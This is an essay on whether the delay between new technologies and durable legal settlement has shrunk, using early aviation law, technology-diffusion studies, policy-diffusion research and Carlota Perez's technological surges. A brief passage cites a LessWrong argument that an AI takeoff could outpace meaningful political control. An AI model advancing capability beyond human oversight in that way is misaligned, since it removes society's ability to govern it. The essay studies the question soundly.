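# Has the lag between technical change and institutional settlement been shrinking?

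## Breakthroughs, settlements and the time between them

New technologies usually come into use before the laws and public bodies that govern them. Railways carried passengers before any government employed a railway inspector, and aviators had been flying for years before any legislature required them to have licences. If this lag has been shrinking since the age of print, societies may be able to cope with faster technical change than they once could, but if it has stayed about the same, faster change means that more of it happens before anyone governs it. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can follow.

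Judging whether the interval between a breakthrough and its settlement has shrunk requires a date for each, and neither date is obvious.

### Choosing the starting date

In *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, Grübler (1996) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is the first demonstration that a technology can work, innovation is its first commercial use, and diffusion is its spread among users and countries. These stages can be years apart, as they were for nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago demonstrated a controlled chain reaction in 1942, the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial electricity sixteen years later, and by the mid-1990s more than a hundred American reactors supplied about a fifth of the country's power.

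Sixteen years is not unusual. Grübler reports that the typical span from invention to first commercial use was about 15 to 40 years across several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries. Many of the lags to be measured are no longer than that, so whether the count starts at invention or at first commercial use can change the result more than a parliament's actions do.

Mass use is even harder to date, because diffusion follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as it nears saturation. Grübler measures its duration as the time from 10 to 90 percent of the final extent. In the United States, that took 31 years for canals, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads, but only 12 for the replacement of horses by cars. Anyone who counts from "mass use" has to choose a point on such a curve and justify it.

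The lag starts at the breakthrough date, which can be the year of invention, first commercial use or mass use. Any of these is defensible if the writer states the choice and applies it to every technology. Someone who counts railways from invention and the internet from mass use will find that lags have shrunk, even if legislatures acted no faster.

A commenter on *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed other starting points for consumer drones, either the first major military use or the year when a civilian could first have bought one cheaply and armed it. This dates the danger rather than the device, which makes sense if the worry is about threats. It also requires judging what was feasible when, which is easy to do in hindsight.

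The same post distinguishes "regulatory delay", where a technology is ready but may not be used until officials permit it, from "regulatory lag", where people can use the technology at once and rules follow in reaction. It puts software, including AI, mostly in the second category, which is the only one relevant to whether law keeps up.

### Choosing the end date

A first rule is the first binding law or order made specifically for a technology, whether or not it lasted. Measuring the lag to the first rule makes governments look quick, because a frightened legislature can pass a stopgap in days. If the lag were measured to the latest overhaul, nothing would ever count as settled, because legislatures never stop amending. A durable settlement falls between the two and is a binding arrangement whose basic structure is still in force 25 years later.

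The 25-year threshold is a working choice with no established standard behind it. It is roughly a generation, long enough for the ministers who wrote a law to have left office and for the technology to have changed a good deal. A five-year threshold would include stopgaps, while a 50-year threshold would exclude arrangements that served for most of a career. For example, federal control of American airline fares and routes passes at 25 years but not at 50. It began with an Act of 1938, Congress started to phase it out in 1978, and the board that ran it closed at the end of 1984, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*.

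No arrangement made after 2001 can have passed the test by 2026, so for the most recent technologies we can give only a minimum length for the lag. Statisticians call this a censored interval.

### Aviation as a worked example

In the usual American account, the lag was 23 years, from the Wright brothers' powered flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's own history, the Act created the country's first organisation responsible for regulating civil aviation. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce licensed pilots, issued airworthiness certificates, designated airways and investigated accidents.

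Even the 1903 date for the first flight is disputed. Scientific American's *Connecticut Proclaims Gustave Whitehead Flew before the Wright Brothers* reviews some of the rival claims, including those for Whitehead and the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont. These would move the date by two or three years at most, while the article's other candidate, the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon of 1783, would move it back 120 years. Powered flight is the better starting point for a law about aeroplanes, though the early statutes often covered balloons and airships as well.

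Britain legislated much sooner. On 24 May 1911, a month before George V's coronation, two members of Parliament asked what the government would do about aeroplanes over the London crowds. According to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, Home Secretary Winston Churchill answered that a short bill was ready and that general legislation "will be necessary in the future". Five days later he presented the bill as "an interim measure" and told the House that a fuller law must follow within two sessions. He also cut the maximum penalties from two years in prison to six months and from £500 to £200, because aviators had taken them for an attack on the invention. One member objected that the bill let the Home Secretary decide alone which areas to close and what counted as dangerous. The bill became law on 2 June, nine days after the first questions and eight years after the Wrights'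 flight.

The fuller law did not follow within two sessions. Parliament amended the Act in 1913, and then the First World War stopped civil flying while improving the aircraft. In February 1919 the Commons passed another stopgap, which was to last until 1 January 1920, "and no longer" (Hansard, 1919). Regulations issued on 30 April 1919 allowed civilians to fly again from 1 May. The fourth attempt, the Air Navigation Act of 23 December 1920, finally provided a lasting law. It gave effect to the international convention signed in Paris in 1919, replaced the Acts of 1911 and 1913, and remained in force until a consolidating statute replaced it in 1949. It therefore passes the 25-year test, and the British lag is 17 years. A commenter under the LessWrong post also arrived at 17 years, but took 1920 as the beginning of British regulation.

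In America, too, aviation regulation began before 1926. In 1908 Kissimmee, Florida, regulated its airspace to a height of 25 miles and set speed limits for low-flying craft, including ornithopters. Air & Space Magazine's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes* calls this the first such law in the nation. Connecticut required aircraft to be registered and their operators licensed from June 1911, fifteen years before Congress required pilots to have licences. Britain's aviation law was six days older than Connecticut's and Kissimmee's was three years older, although the local history *Airborne Pioneers* calls Connecticut's the world's first. Connecticut's was a more serious piece of regulation than either, and other states copied it.

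If the test requires the same statute and the same agency to last, the Act of 1926 fails it, as does the reorganization of 1938, and the American settlement would date to 1958, a lag of 55 years. Dwight Morrow, the banker whose board of inquiry prepared the ground for the 1926 Act, reported that "no solution proposed at this time can be lasting". In 1938 Congress moved civil aviation out of the Commerce Department into an independent authority. In 1940 President Roosevelt split that authority in two and put both halves back under Commerce. In 1958, after a series of midair collisions, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency.

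The looser reading is more sensible. In 1951 a federal civil agency still licensed pilots, certified aircraft and controlled traffic along the airways, much as the Act of 1926 had laid down. The change since then was mostly in which office was in charge. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* likewise treats the Acts of 1926 and 1938 as parts of one move from scattered oversight to an organised framework. The settlement date therefore remains 1926, though this depends on a judgement about what counts as basic structure, which another historian could fairly dispute.

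The table compares these end points with two starting dates, 1903 and 25 August 1919, when a daily service between London and Paris began. That service is a candidate for first commercial use. The RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919* lists it as the world's first scheduled daily international airline service.

| End point | Year | Years from 1903 | Years from 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissimmee ordinance (first local rule) | 1908 | 5 | −11 |
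| British Aerial Navigation Act (first national rule in Britain) | 1911 | 8 | −8 |
| British Air Navigation Act (durable settlement) | 1920 | 17 | 1 |
| US Air Commerce Act (durable settlement) | 1926 | 23 | 7 |
| US Civil Aeronautics Act (overhaul) | 1938 | 35 | 19 |
| US Federal Aviation Act (overhaul) | 1958 | 55 | 39 |

Some of the numbers are negative because law can arrive before commercial use does, sometimes because businesses ask for it. The Centennial of Flight Commission says the 1926 Act was passed at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Counting from mass air travel, which came decades later, would put the American lag well below zero and make the settlement look like one of the causes of air travel's spread.

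The choice of country also affects the measured lag, because laws take time to spread from one country to another. Grübler, drawing on a 1936 article by Earl Pemberton, notes that England issued the first postage stamps in 1840 and that a sample of 37 independent states took close to fifty years to follow. The lag in the first country to act may differ from the lag in a typical country by more than the lags of two technologies a century apart differ from each other.

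### Recognition and response

A single figure for the lag combines two different delays, the time a government takes to recognise that a matter needs law and the time it then takes to agree on one. Recognition leaves fewer traces than a signed statute, so it helps to date it by the earliest official statement from a national body that legislation is necessary.

Britain's recognition of the matter can be dated to Churchill's answer of May 1911, though one could argue for 1910, when the government sent delegates to a Paris conference on air navigation that broke up without a treaty. Using the 1911 date, recognition took eight years and the durable settlement another nine. In the United States, the NACA, the federal advisory committee on aeronautics, reported in 1920 that it had agreed with the military air services and other agencies on a draft law for a bureau to regulate commercial flying.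 On that dating, the federal government took 17 years to recognise the matter and six more to respond. It was slower than the British government overall but took less time after recognition.

Working out what the law should contain took up very little of those six years. President Harding asked Congress for an aviation bureau in April 1921. In January 1923 Representative Winslow introduced what Aviation Week (1923) described as comprehensive federal air legislation, but it did not become law. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs attributes the failures to "a mixture of indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness", and to a fear that federal rules would usurp the powers of the states. Coolidge then appointed Morrow's board, which first met on 27 September 1925 and reported a little over a month later. The Act was signed within eight months of that first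 meeting.

The states' rights quarrel ended in a compromise. Congress limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying but required everyone on the airways to follow federal traffic rules. The states kept a power over local flying that, Downs says, they never used. Downs credits Coolidge with breaking the stalemate. Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*, points instead to the constitutional division between states and federal government, the 1919 convention and the practical experience of flying across the Canadian border. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the response took years because people disagreed about who should have the power to regulate flying.

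### Settlement lag and relative lag

The settlement lag is the number of calendar years from the breakthrough date to the durable settlement. It does not show how much the technology changed in the meantime. Between 1903 and 1926, aircraft went from short hops over a beach to crossing the Atlantic nonstop, and in 1924 Army pilots flew around the world, all before any Act of Congress required a pilot to hold a licence.

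The relative lag is the lag in calendar years multiplied by a speed-up factor. This factor is the number of years of technical progress at the earlier pace that now happen in one calendar year.

relative lag = settlement lag × speed-up factor

Suppose the settlement lag is 20 years. At the old pace the factor is 1, and 20 years' worth of progress happens before the law settles. If technology moves ten times as fast and lawmakers still take 20 years, the relative lag is 200 years of old-pace progress. If they halve their time to 10 years, the relative lag is still 100 years. To get it back to 20, they would have to finish in two calendar years. A shrinking settlement lag therefore doesn't prove that society is keeping up, because the lag has to shrink at least as fast as the factor grows.

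The multiplication works only if the factor stays constant. If it changes, we multiply each period by its own factor and add the results. Five years at the old pace followed by five at ten times that pace equal 5 + 50, or 55, years at the old pace.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability that would begin once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Each improved system would help build the next, so the speed-up factor could keep rising while legislators were still writing laws.

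The LessWrong post, whose notes date from June 2013, argues that because political systems respond on the scale of political cycles, an AI "takeoff" (the climb from ordinary to overwhelming capability) could last half a decade or more and still be too fast for any meaningful political control. The argument rests on a handful of cases, chiefly computer hacking and high-frequency trading. The author estimated each lag individually after finding that almost nobody had compiled such data.

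## The view that settlements come faster than they used to

People who think the lag has shrunk can cite research on how fast technologies spread between countries and how fast laws spread between governments. They can add that new technologies now arrive with agencies, statutes and courts already in place that did not exist for earlier ones. None of the studies measures a settlement lag, so the case is an inference that could fail at any step.

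### Technologies spread faster

Governments seldom regulate technologies that few people use. Accidents, complaints and lobbying all grow with the number of users, so a technology that spreads in ten years should bring demands for rules much sooner than one that takes fifty.

There is good evidence that technologies now spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates how long 139 countries took to start using 31 technologies, from spindles (1779) to fourth-generation mobile networks (2009). The average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, was 41 years. According to the paper's summary, the lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000.

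Few countries recorded the arrival of their first tractor, so Fink and colleagues infer the date from the shape of later usage. The method goes back to Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and put the average lag at 45 years. In simplified form, the equation is

log of usage = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the calendar year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The constant a reflects how intensively a country uses the technology, and it moves the whole curve up or down. The lag D moves the curve sideways. The two are distinguishable because a logarithm climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

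Suppose a technology is invented in 1900, and one country adopts it at once and another adopts it 30 years later. Between 1935 and 1940, the last term rises from ln 35 to ln 40 in the early country, a gain of 0.13, and from ln 5 to ln 10 in the late one, a gain of 0.69. A curve that still bends sharply in the late 1930s therefore points to a late start, however many machines the country owns. To estimate all the lags together, the researchers guess them, fit the rest of the equation, use that fit to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

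The method often fails to produce a usable estimate. Fink and colleagues discard estimates that are statistically imprecise or that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. That leaves 1,275 of 2,233 country-technology pairs, or 57 percent.

The headline figures also don't match the detailed results. The only technologies in the sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, whose average lags are 7 and 2 years, not 15. The usable estimates average about 55 years for technologies from before 1950 and between 16 and 17 years for later ones, so the figure of 15 may describe the whole period after 1950, though the fall is large either way.

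But some of it comes from the choice of starting date. These are the starting events and average lags for the technologies that Fink and colleagues added to the older data:

| Technology | Event counted as invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 |
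| 2G networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 |
| 3G networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
| 4G networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

The lags for solar power and electric cars start from a laboratory cell and a prototype, while the lag for mobile networks starts from launch, after years of development. Mixing invention dates with dates of first commercial use in this way can make lags appear to shrink.

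The claim that the fall in adoption lags has accelerated needs particular care. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag drops by 0.92 percent for each later year of invention, and among those invented afterwards by 5.7 percent. But the later group consists entirely of 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of one technology, and many phone companies already had masts and customers when the newer generations arrived. Only 12 of the estimates come from advanced economies, so Fink and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. The data also stop in 2023, so a country that had not yet begun to use 4G could not contribute a long lag, whereas lags for spindles could be observed over two centuries.

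The evidence for the longer trend is stronger, but much of that trend consists of poorer countries catching up. For each year later that a technology was invented, the adoption lag is 1.22 percent shorter in developing economies and 0.68 percent shorter in advanced ones. Over a century, the lag falls by about 70 percent in developing economies and by about half in advanced ones. Faster catching up means that a typical country gets a new technology sooner, but it has little effect on when the pioneering country has to deal with it, since a country that invents something usually has it from the start.

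An adoption lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, and the spread within the country comes afterwards. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, measured that later stage with a dataset called HATCH (Historical Adoption of Technologies). They began with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 series, on 112 technologies, that an S-shaped curve fitted well enough. Each curve has a steepness, k, which converts into the time from 10 to 90 percent of the final level:

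growth duration = ln 81 / k, or about 4.4 / k

The median steepness was 0.16, which gives a duration of 27.5 years. The median duration was 44 years for the oldest technology, commercialised in 1743, and 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011.

A shift towards small, cheap products does not seem to be the only reason recent technologies spread faster. Greene and colleagues found that small, cheap and short-lived products spread faster, and that complex or customised ones spread more slowly. But the year of commercialisation still predicted speed when they held unit size, use of materials or lifetime constant, one at a time. The prediction is loose, since no combination of characteristics they tried explained more than 32 percent of the variation, and the scatter was widest among the newest technologies.

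Generative AI is an extreme case. Fink and colleagues report that the United States' share of global ChatGPT traffic fell from more than 70 percent at launch to about 25 percent a month later, and that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023. Many governments therefore encountered the technology at almost the same time, and the first AI laws followed within a few years.

So the pressure for rules probably builds earlier than it used to. That should lead people to recognise the need for rules sooner, but it need not shorten the time they then take to respond. In American aviation, most of that time went on a dispute over federal and state power. More aeroplanes might have made the dispute more urgent, but Congress would still have had to work out how to resolve it.

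Faster spread can even leave the law further behind. Suppose a legislature takes 17 years to pass a law, as Britain's did with aviation, and the technology starts to spread at the beginning of that period. If the technology takes 44 years to spread, the law passes before the halfway point, and most eventual users adopt the technology after that. If it takes seven years, the law passes a decade after nearly everyone has adopted it.

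### Governments copy one another faster

A government that copies another's law avoids much of the work of designing one, and it can see what happened to the first government to adopt it. If copying has become quicker, settlements should at least spread faster once someone has reached one.

Researchers usually study this in the American states, because there are dozens of them and each has a legislature. Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) founded the field with a study of 88 programmes, in areas from welfare and highways to professional licensing. Walker gave each state a score for each programme, from 1 for the first state to adopt it down to 0 for the last. If adoptions ran from 1910 to 1950, a state that acted in 1920 scored 30/40, or 0.75. He then averaged each state's scores to show which states tended to lead.

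*The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States* (Baumgartner 2006), an appreciation that borrows Walker's title, traces the idea to an internship programme that Walker ran in Michigan's capital. Lawmakers there often asked officials whether other states offered precedents. Walker also noticed that experts were forming national professional communities and talking more to one another than to local politicians. He expected the states to adopt new programmes faster over time. As an example of copying, he mentions in a footnote that seventeen states reproduced an Arkansas price-control statute, itself taken from a retail druggists' model, verbatim or with minor changes.

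Baumgartner suspects that many people now cite Walker's article just to support the assumption that policies spread rapidly. Walker was equally interested in policies that did not spread. He also conceded that some of the pattern in his diffusion times was an artefact. Older programmes had had time to reach the last reluctant states, so their diffusion times were long, while recent programmes looked quick partly because the slowest states had not yet adopted them.

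Later researchers dealt with these censored intervals by borrowing survival models from medicine. A survival model estimates the chance that a state which has not yet adopted a policy will do so in the next year. A state that has not acted when the data end counts as still waiting, so researchers don't have to invent an adoption date for it. Studies of speed itself had relied on carefully chosen cases or had sorted policies into fast and slow. Mallinson (2016), in *Building a Better Speed Trap*, proposed a continuous measure and used it to compare periods and subjects. He also found preliminary evidence that clusters of policies spread faster than the average policy on its own.

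Whether adoption has sped up depends partly on the measure. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) point out in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* that Walker's score cannot detect a general acceleration, because if every state adopted every policy twice as fast, all the scores would stay the same. They proposed a simpler rate, the number of policies that states adopt in a period divided by the number they could have adopted, with each unadopted policy counted once for every year it was available. Across 137 policies, the rate rose from 0.042 in 1912–1958 to 0.046 in 1959–2009. At a constant rate, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so it fell from about 24 years to 22. Walker's score fell from 0.37 to 0.28 on the same data, a decline that Boehmke and Skinner attribute to the score's poor handling of unfinished adoptions.

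They also traced the rate back to 1804. It rose by about a quarter of a percentage point every twenty years, but it regularly doubled and then halved. With swings that large, how much the rate seems to accelerate between two periods depends a good deal on where the periods begin and end.

Their policies came from published studies, interest groups and think tanks, and they call the collection a convenience sample. This could bias the result towards acceleration, because a law from the 1920s had eighty years to spread widely enough to be studied, while one from 2000 had only ten. But the policies they added spread more slowly than Walker's originals, so the additions do not explain the rise. Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, ran a related check on a larger database while testing whether a policy's complexity and public prominence affect its speed. Their basic result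 held under one reweighting of the sample but differed considerably between the collections that make up the database. They found that complexity makes the effect of prominence on speed more negative. Rules for a new technology are often both prominent and complex, so public attention may speed them up less than it does simpler laws.

Even where adoption sped up, the reason may not be that states copied one another. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, objected that Walker had treated a state's entry into a federal grant programme like a law the state adopted on its own. Federal money can lead many states to adopt a programme quickly without any of them learning from another. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, offered states federal funds from January 1966. Twenty-six states joined within a year, and nearly all within four. Mallinson also found that federal incentives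 speed adoption.

Gray chose laws that were free of federal influence as far as possible, twelve of them, and modelled copying directly. In her equation the share of states that adopt in a given year is

b × A × (L − A)

where A is the share that already have the law, L is the largest share that will ever adopt it, and b is the strength of the influence that adopters have on the rest. When half the states have a law that all will eventually accept, a b of 0.38 adds four or five states in the next year, and a b of 0.05 adds fewer than one. The higher value is Gray's estimate for old-age assistance, which went through all 48 states between 1923 and 1938. The lower one is for compulsory schooling, which took from 1852 to 1918. That looks like acceleration until one reaches fair employment laws, which began to spread in 1945 and have a b of only 0.06. The subject of the law seems to have mattered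 at least as much as its date. And for only six of the twelve did a model with copying fit significantly better than one without it.

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) is the best test of whether the rise continued. It covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. The chance that a state without a given law would adopt it in a given year rose from 3 percent in the early decades to 5 percent in the latest, and most of the acceleration came after 2000. More laws now have between 11 and 20 adopters by their tenth year, and fewer have under ten, but the share with more than 20 has not changed.

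Political parties are the most likely explanation. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether neighbouring states had it, but since 2000 it has been whether states controlled by the same party have it. DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change by simulating the spread of a law from California. The law spreads through the West with the coefficients of the 1990s, but with those of the 2010s it becomes less likely to reach Utah and Arizona and concentrates in Oregon, Washington and the Northeast. The expansion of Medicaid after the Affordable Care Act followed this pattern. Many Republican states declined it even though the federal government at first paid the full cost for newly eligible people, a better offer than in 1966.

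If twenty friendly states pass a law quickly and the others don't pass it, the country has two legal regimes. When a technology crosses state lines, this split may delay a national settlement, but it could also persuade the industry to ask Congress for one, as the aviation industry did in the 1920s.

A more basic limit of all these studies is that they measure time only from the first state's adoption of a policy. Walker defined an innovation as a programme new to the state adopting it, "no matter how old the program may be", so his data omit the years between a technology's appearance and the first law about it. For aviation, a study of this kind would begin with Connecticut's law of 1911 and omit the eight years since the Wrights' flight. It would then record other states copying Connecticut, although the durable settlement came from Congress fifteen years after Connecticut's law. Most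 of the policies also don't concern technologies. The largest categories in DellaVigna and Kim's sample are education, abortion, health, crime and intoxication.

Faster copying can shorten the lag in a typical country, but not in the first country to act. If governments now imitate one another more quickly, latecomers should trail by less than they did in adopting postage stamps. The American evidence makes this plausible among politically similar states but gives much less reason to expect it among politically different ones.

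### New technologies inherit institutions

When the Wright brothers first flew, no federal office licensed pilots or investigated crashes, and politicians had yet to argue over whether the federal government or the states should do so. Someone who builds a new kind of aircraft in America now deals with an agency that has inspectors, airworthiness rules and several decades of court decisions to draw on. The agency can extend its rules by regulation, and judges can apply the ordinary law of negligence to a machine they have never seen. If the delay comes from founding an agency and dividing power between levels of government, later technologies should be able to avoid much of it.

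Of the three arguments, the one about inherited institutions bears most directly on settlement, because it concerns the response to new technology. Even if spread and copying have both become faster, the first statute on each new technology could still take years. Inherited institutions would shorten that delay, and because they accumulate, the effect should grow over time.

Small drones show that existing law can be extended to a new technology quickly, but also that the extension can easily be overturned. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered owners to register their drones, using powers Congress had already granted it over aircraft in general, so it needed no new agency or Act. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the order as it applied to hobbyists, because a 2012 statute barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored registration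 that December. The episode took two years, compared with 23 years from the Wrights' flight to the Air Commerce Act, but it still required Congress to legislate.

Counting lags may understate the benefit of inheriting old law. When an old statute covers a new device adequately, nobody writes a new rule for it, and the device never appears in a list of lags. Historians write about the technologies that old law didn't cover adequately. A sample of those cases could show no improvement even if governments were absorbing a growing share of new technologies without trouble.

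But inheriting institutions is not new. English judges were applying old doctrines to new trades long before the railway, and Parliament had plenty of precedents in 1830. For the lag to have shrunk, the inheritance must have become more useful, and a larger stock of institutions is not always more useful. Each agency has its own powers and allies, and when a technology falls under several of them, they may have to settle who is in charge before anyone can set the rules. The states' claim to authority over flying was an obstacle of this kind in the 1920s. Even an agency with clear authority must write the rules, which can be slow.

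There is little direct evidence on whether inherited capacity speeds up new law. DellaVigna and Kim studied a closely related question, which states introduce policies first. They found no sign that large and rich states lead, as they would if resources and expertise mattered most. California ranks first, but Texas and Florida are in the middle and Connecticut, a small state, is near the top. However, population and income are rough measures of institutional capacity, and neither shows whether a state already had an agency suited to the issue.

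Greene and colleagues found that technologies spread faster in countries whose governments have greater capacity to carry out policy. So even if a capable state produces its rules sooner than a weak one, it might have more users to deal with when they take effect.

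## The view that institutions keep the same pace or fall further behind

Some writers think societies take about as long to absorb each wave of technology as they took to absorb the last, so they doubt that settlements are coming faster. Others believe the gap between technology and law is widening. The first group is referring to calendar years, while the second usually means the relative lag.

### Perez and the half-century surge

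The best-known argument that the lag is roughly constant comes from the Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez. She argues that technologies arrive in clusters, each built around a cheap input such as coal, oil or microchips and a new infrastructure such as railways or the internet. Each cluster takes roughly half a century to spread through the economy, a process she calls a great surge of development.

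A surge begins with an installation period, which Perez puts at 20 to 30 years or more in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), a post on her site The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions. Financiers back the new technologies, governments mostly avoid intervening, and many older industries and skills lose their value. Investors put too much money into too few new firms, creating a bubble that bursts. During the recession that follows, which Perez calls the turning point, governments rein in finance, reverse some of the rise in inequality and build institutions suited to the new technologies. If these reforms succeed, a deployment period of about two decades begins, in which the technologies spread through the whole economy and far more people benefit.

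Institutions take time to adapt because people who did well under the old technologies resist the change. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) suggests that resistance to Roosevelt's New Deal helped prolong the stagnation of the 1930s, and that Americans accepted a full welfare state only after government and industry had worked together during the war. The richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income before the crash of 1929 and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. Perez doesn't think technology determines the outcome, since mass production served Keynesian democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

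Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, dates the start of each surge by a "big bang", an innovation striking enough to show entrepreneurs what profits were possible. The last two columns of the table are differences between her dates.

| Start | Innovation | Turning point | Years from start to end of turning point | Years to the next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill | 1793–97 | 26 | 58 |
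| 1829 | The *Rocket* locomotive | 1848–50 | 21 | 46 |
| 1875 | Carnegie's steel plant | 1890–95 | 20 | 33 |
| 1908 | Ford's Model T | 1929–43 (US) | 35 | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | 2000–03 and from 2008 | at least 54 | at least 54 |

The count in the bottom row runs to October 2025, when Perez said in an interview that the turning point was still under way (Lebdioui 2025, *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*).

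The gaps between starts shorten until 1908 and then nearly double, so the acceleration visible by 1930 did not continue into the next revolution. The four completed gaps average 50 years but vary too widely to be called constant. One can say only that they show no lasting tendency to shorten.

The time between revolutions isn't a lag, but the fourth column is closer to one, because it runs from a technology's arrival to the point where, on Perez's account, institutions have caught up with it. That interval fell slightly over the first three surges, rose to 35 years in the fourth, and has now passed 54 in the fifth. (The figure for the fourth surge drops to 25 if Europe's turning point, which ended in 1933, replaces the American one.) By this measure, the institutional response to computers is the slowest of the five.

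The length of a turning point is a different measure from the settlement lag used for aviation. A turning point ends when a boom begins, and Perez credits the boom to a broad framework of policy. For mass production, that framework included the welfare state, subsidised suburbs and the Bretton Woods monetary order, none of which regulated cars. A country could therefore regulate each new device promptly and still spend decades at a turning point because it had failed to tax, house or retrain people in ways that suited the new economy.

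### Whether AI begins a new surge

The series of gaps depends on whether AI counts as a separate revolution. Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI belongs to the revolution that began with the microprocessor, possibly as a third leap after computers and the internet, because AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful processors. She compares AI to plastics, which changed nearly every industry from the 1930s onwards but belonged to the age of mass production. She likewise treats electricity as a branch of the age of steel, because electrical equipment and long-distance cables required cheap steel. A sixth revolution might eventually combine AI with biotechnology and new materials.

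Dependence on an earlier technology can't by itself rule out a new revolution. Cars needed cheap steel, yet Perez starts a new revolution with the Model T. Her better argument is that no single technology is enough, however powerful, because a revolution is a cluster of related industries with its own cheap input and infrastructure. By that test, AI could still come to count as a revolution of its own if a family of products that owes little to the earlier digital economy grows up around it.

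In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) compare several rival ways of dating technological revolutions, and the gaps between revolutions follow no common trend. Klaus Schwab, who popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", dates the first three to 1784, 1870 and 1969 and the fourth to about the present. If the fourth began in 2016, when he published his book on it, the gaps are 86, 99 and 47 years, and revolutions are arriving faster. The economist Robert Gordon counts only three, starting in 1750, 1870 and 1972, with gaps of 120 and 102 years. Andrew Tylecote dates each wave from the start of its economic upswing, in 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945, which gives gaps of 70, 46 and 49 years. Whether revolutions appear to be arriving faster depends heavily on whether one counts AI and the microchip as part of the same revolution.

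### Dates chosen in hindsight

All of these writers chose their dates knowing how things had turned out. Roehner (2003) gave Perez's book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* a very enthusiastic review, but warned that five cases are very few. If the mechanism has more than five adjustable features, they outnumber the observations, and firm conclusions become risky. He wanted more numbers in place of narrative, and suggested enlarging the sample with upheavals in single industries, such as those that nylon and jet airliners caused.

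Perez fitted her theory to past events, and only the fifth surge has provided later ones to test it against. According to Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business, the introduction to her 2002 book presented the dotcom crash as the turning point. Roehner, applying her stages in January 2003, thought the economy had already reached "synergy", the phase that follows it. Perez later extended the turning point to include the financial crisis of 2008, and in 2012 she wrote that the pendulum was ready to swing back. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s. By 2025 she was telling Lebdioui that the installation period and the turning point had both lasted longer than in any earlier surge, and that a golden age was possible but governments were doing little to bring it about.

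Perez has also changed some of the older dates. In 2015 she dated the start of the age of mass production to the Model T in 1908, but in 2024 she dated it to Ford's assembly line in 1913, which changes the last two gaps from 33 and 63 years to 38 and 58. Her charts place the Belle Époque, the golden age that was supposed to spread the benefits of the steel revolution, after a recession that ended in 1895. In the 2025 interview she dates it from 1871, four years before that revolution began.

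Perez comes closest to answering this objection when she says that the dating is "inevitably fuzzy" and that the regularity lies in the type of process, which can vary in length. She also had a reasonable case for revising earlier scholars' dates. Schumpeter's scheme put the 1920s in a downswing, although in the United States they were boom years in which many of the technologies behind the post-war expansion first spread. She and Murray Leach go further and argue that nobody can judge a periodisation correct or incorrect, because each is a theory built to answer a particular question.

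That defends the theory as a guide to what governments did after earlier crashes, but makes it much weaker evidence about the length of lags. If a turning point lasts as long as governments take to act, as Perez says, the theory fits a turning point of two years as well as one of twenty. Her work gives some reason to doubt that institutional adjustment has become quicker, but it can't establish a fixed interval, and she no longer seems to be trying to establish one.

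### Ogburn's cultural lag

The idea of a widening gap is older than Perez's work. The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn set out its classic form in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as tools, machines and buildings, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to it. Because the parts of a culture depend on one another, a change in machines requires a change in laws. The laws usually change later, and Ogburn called this delay cultural lag.

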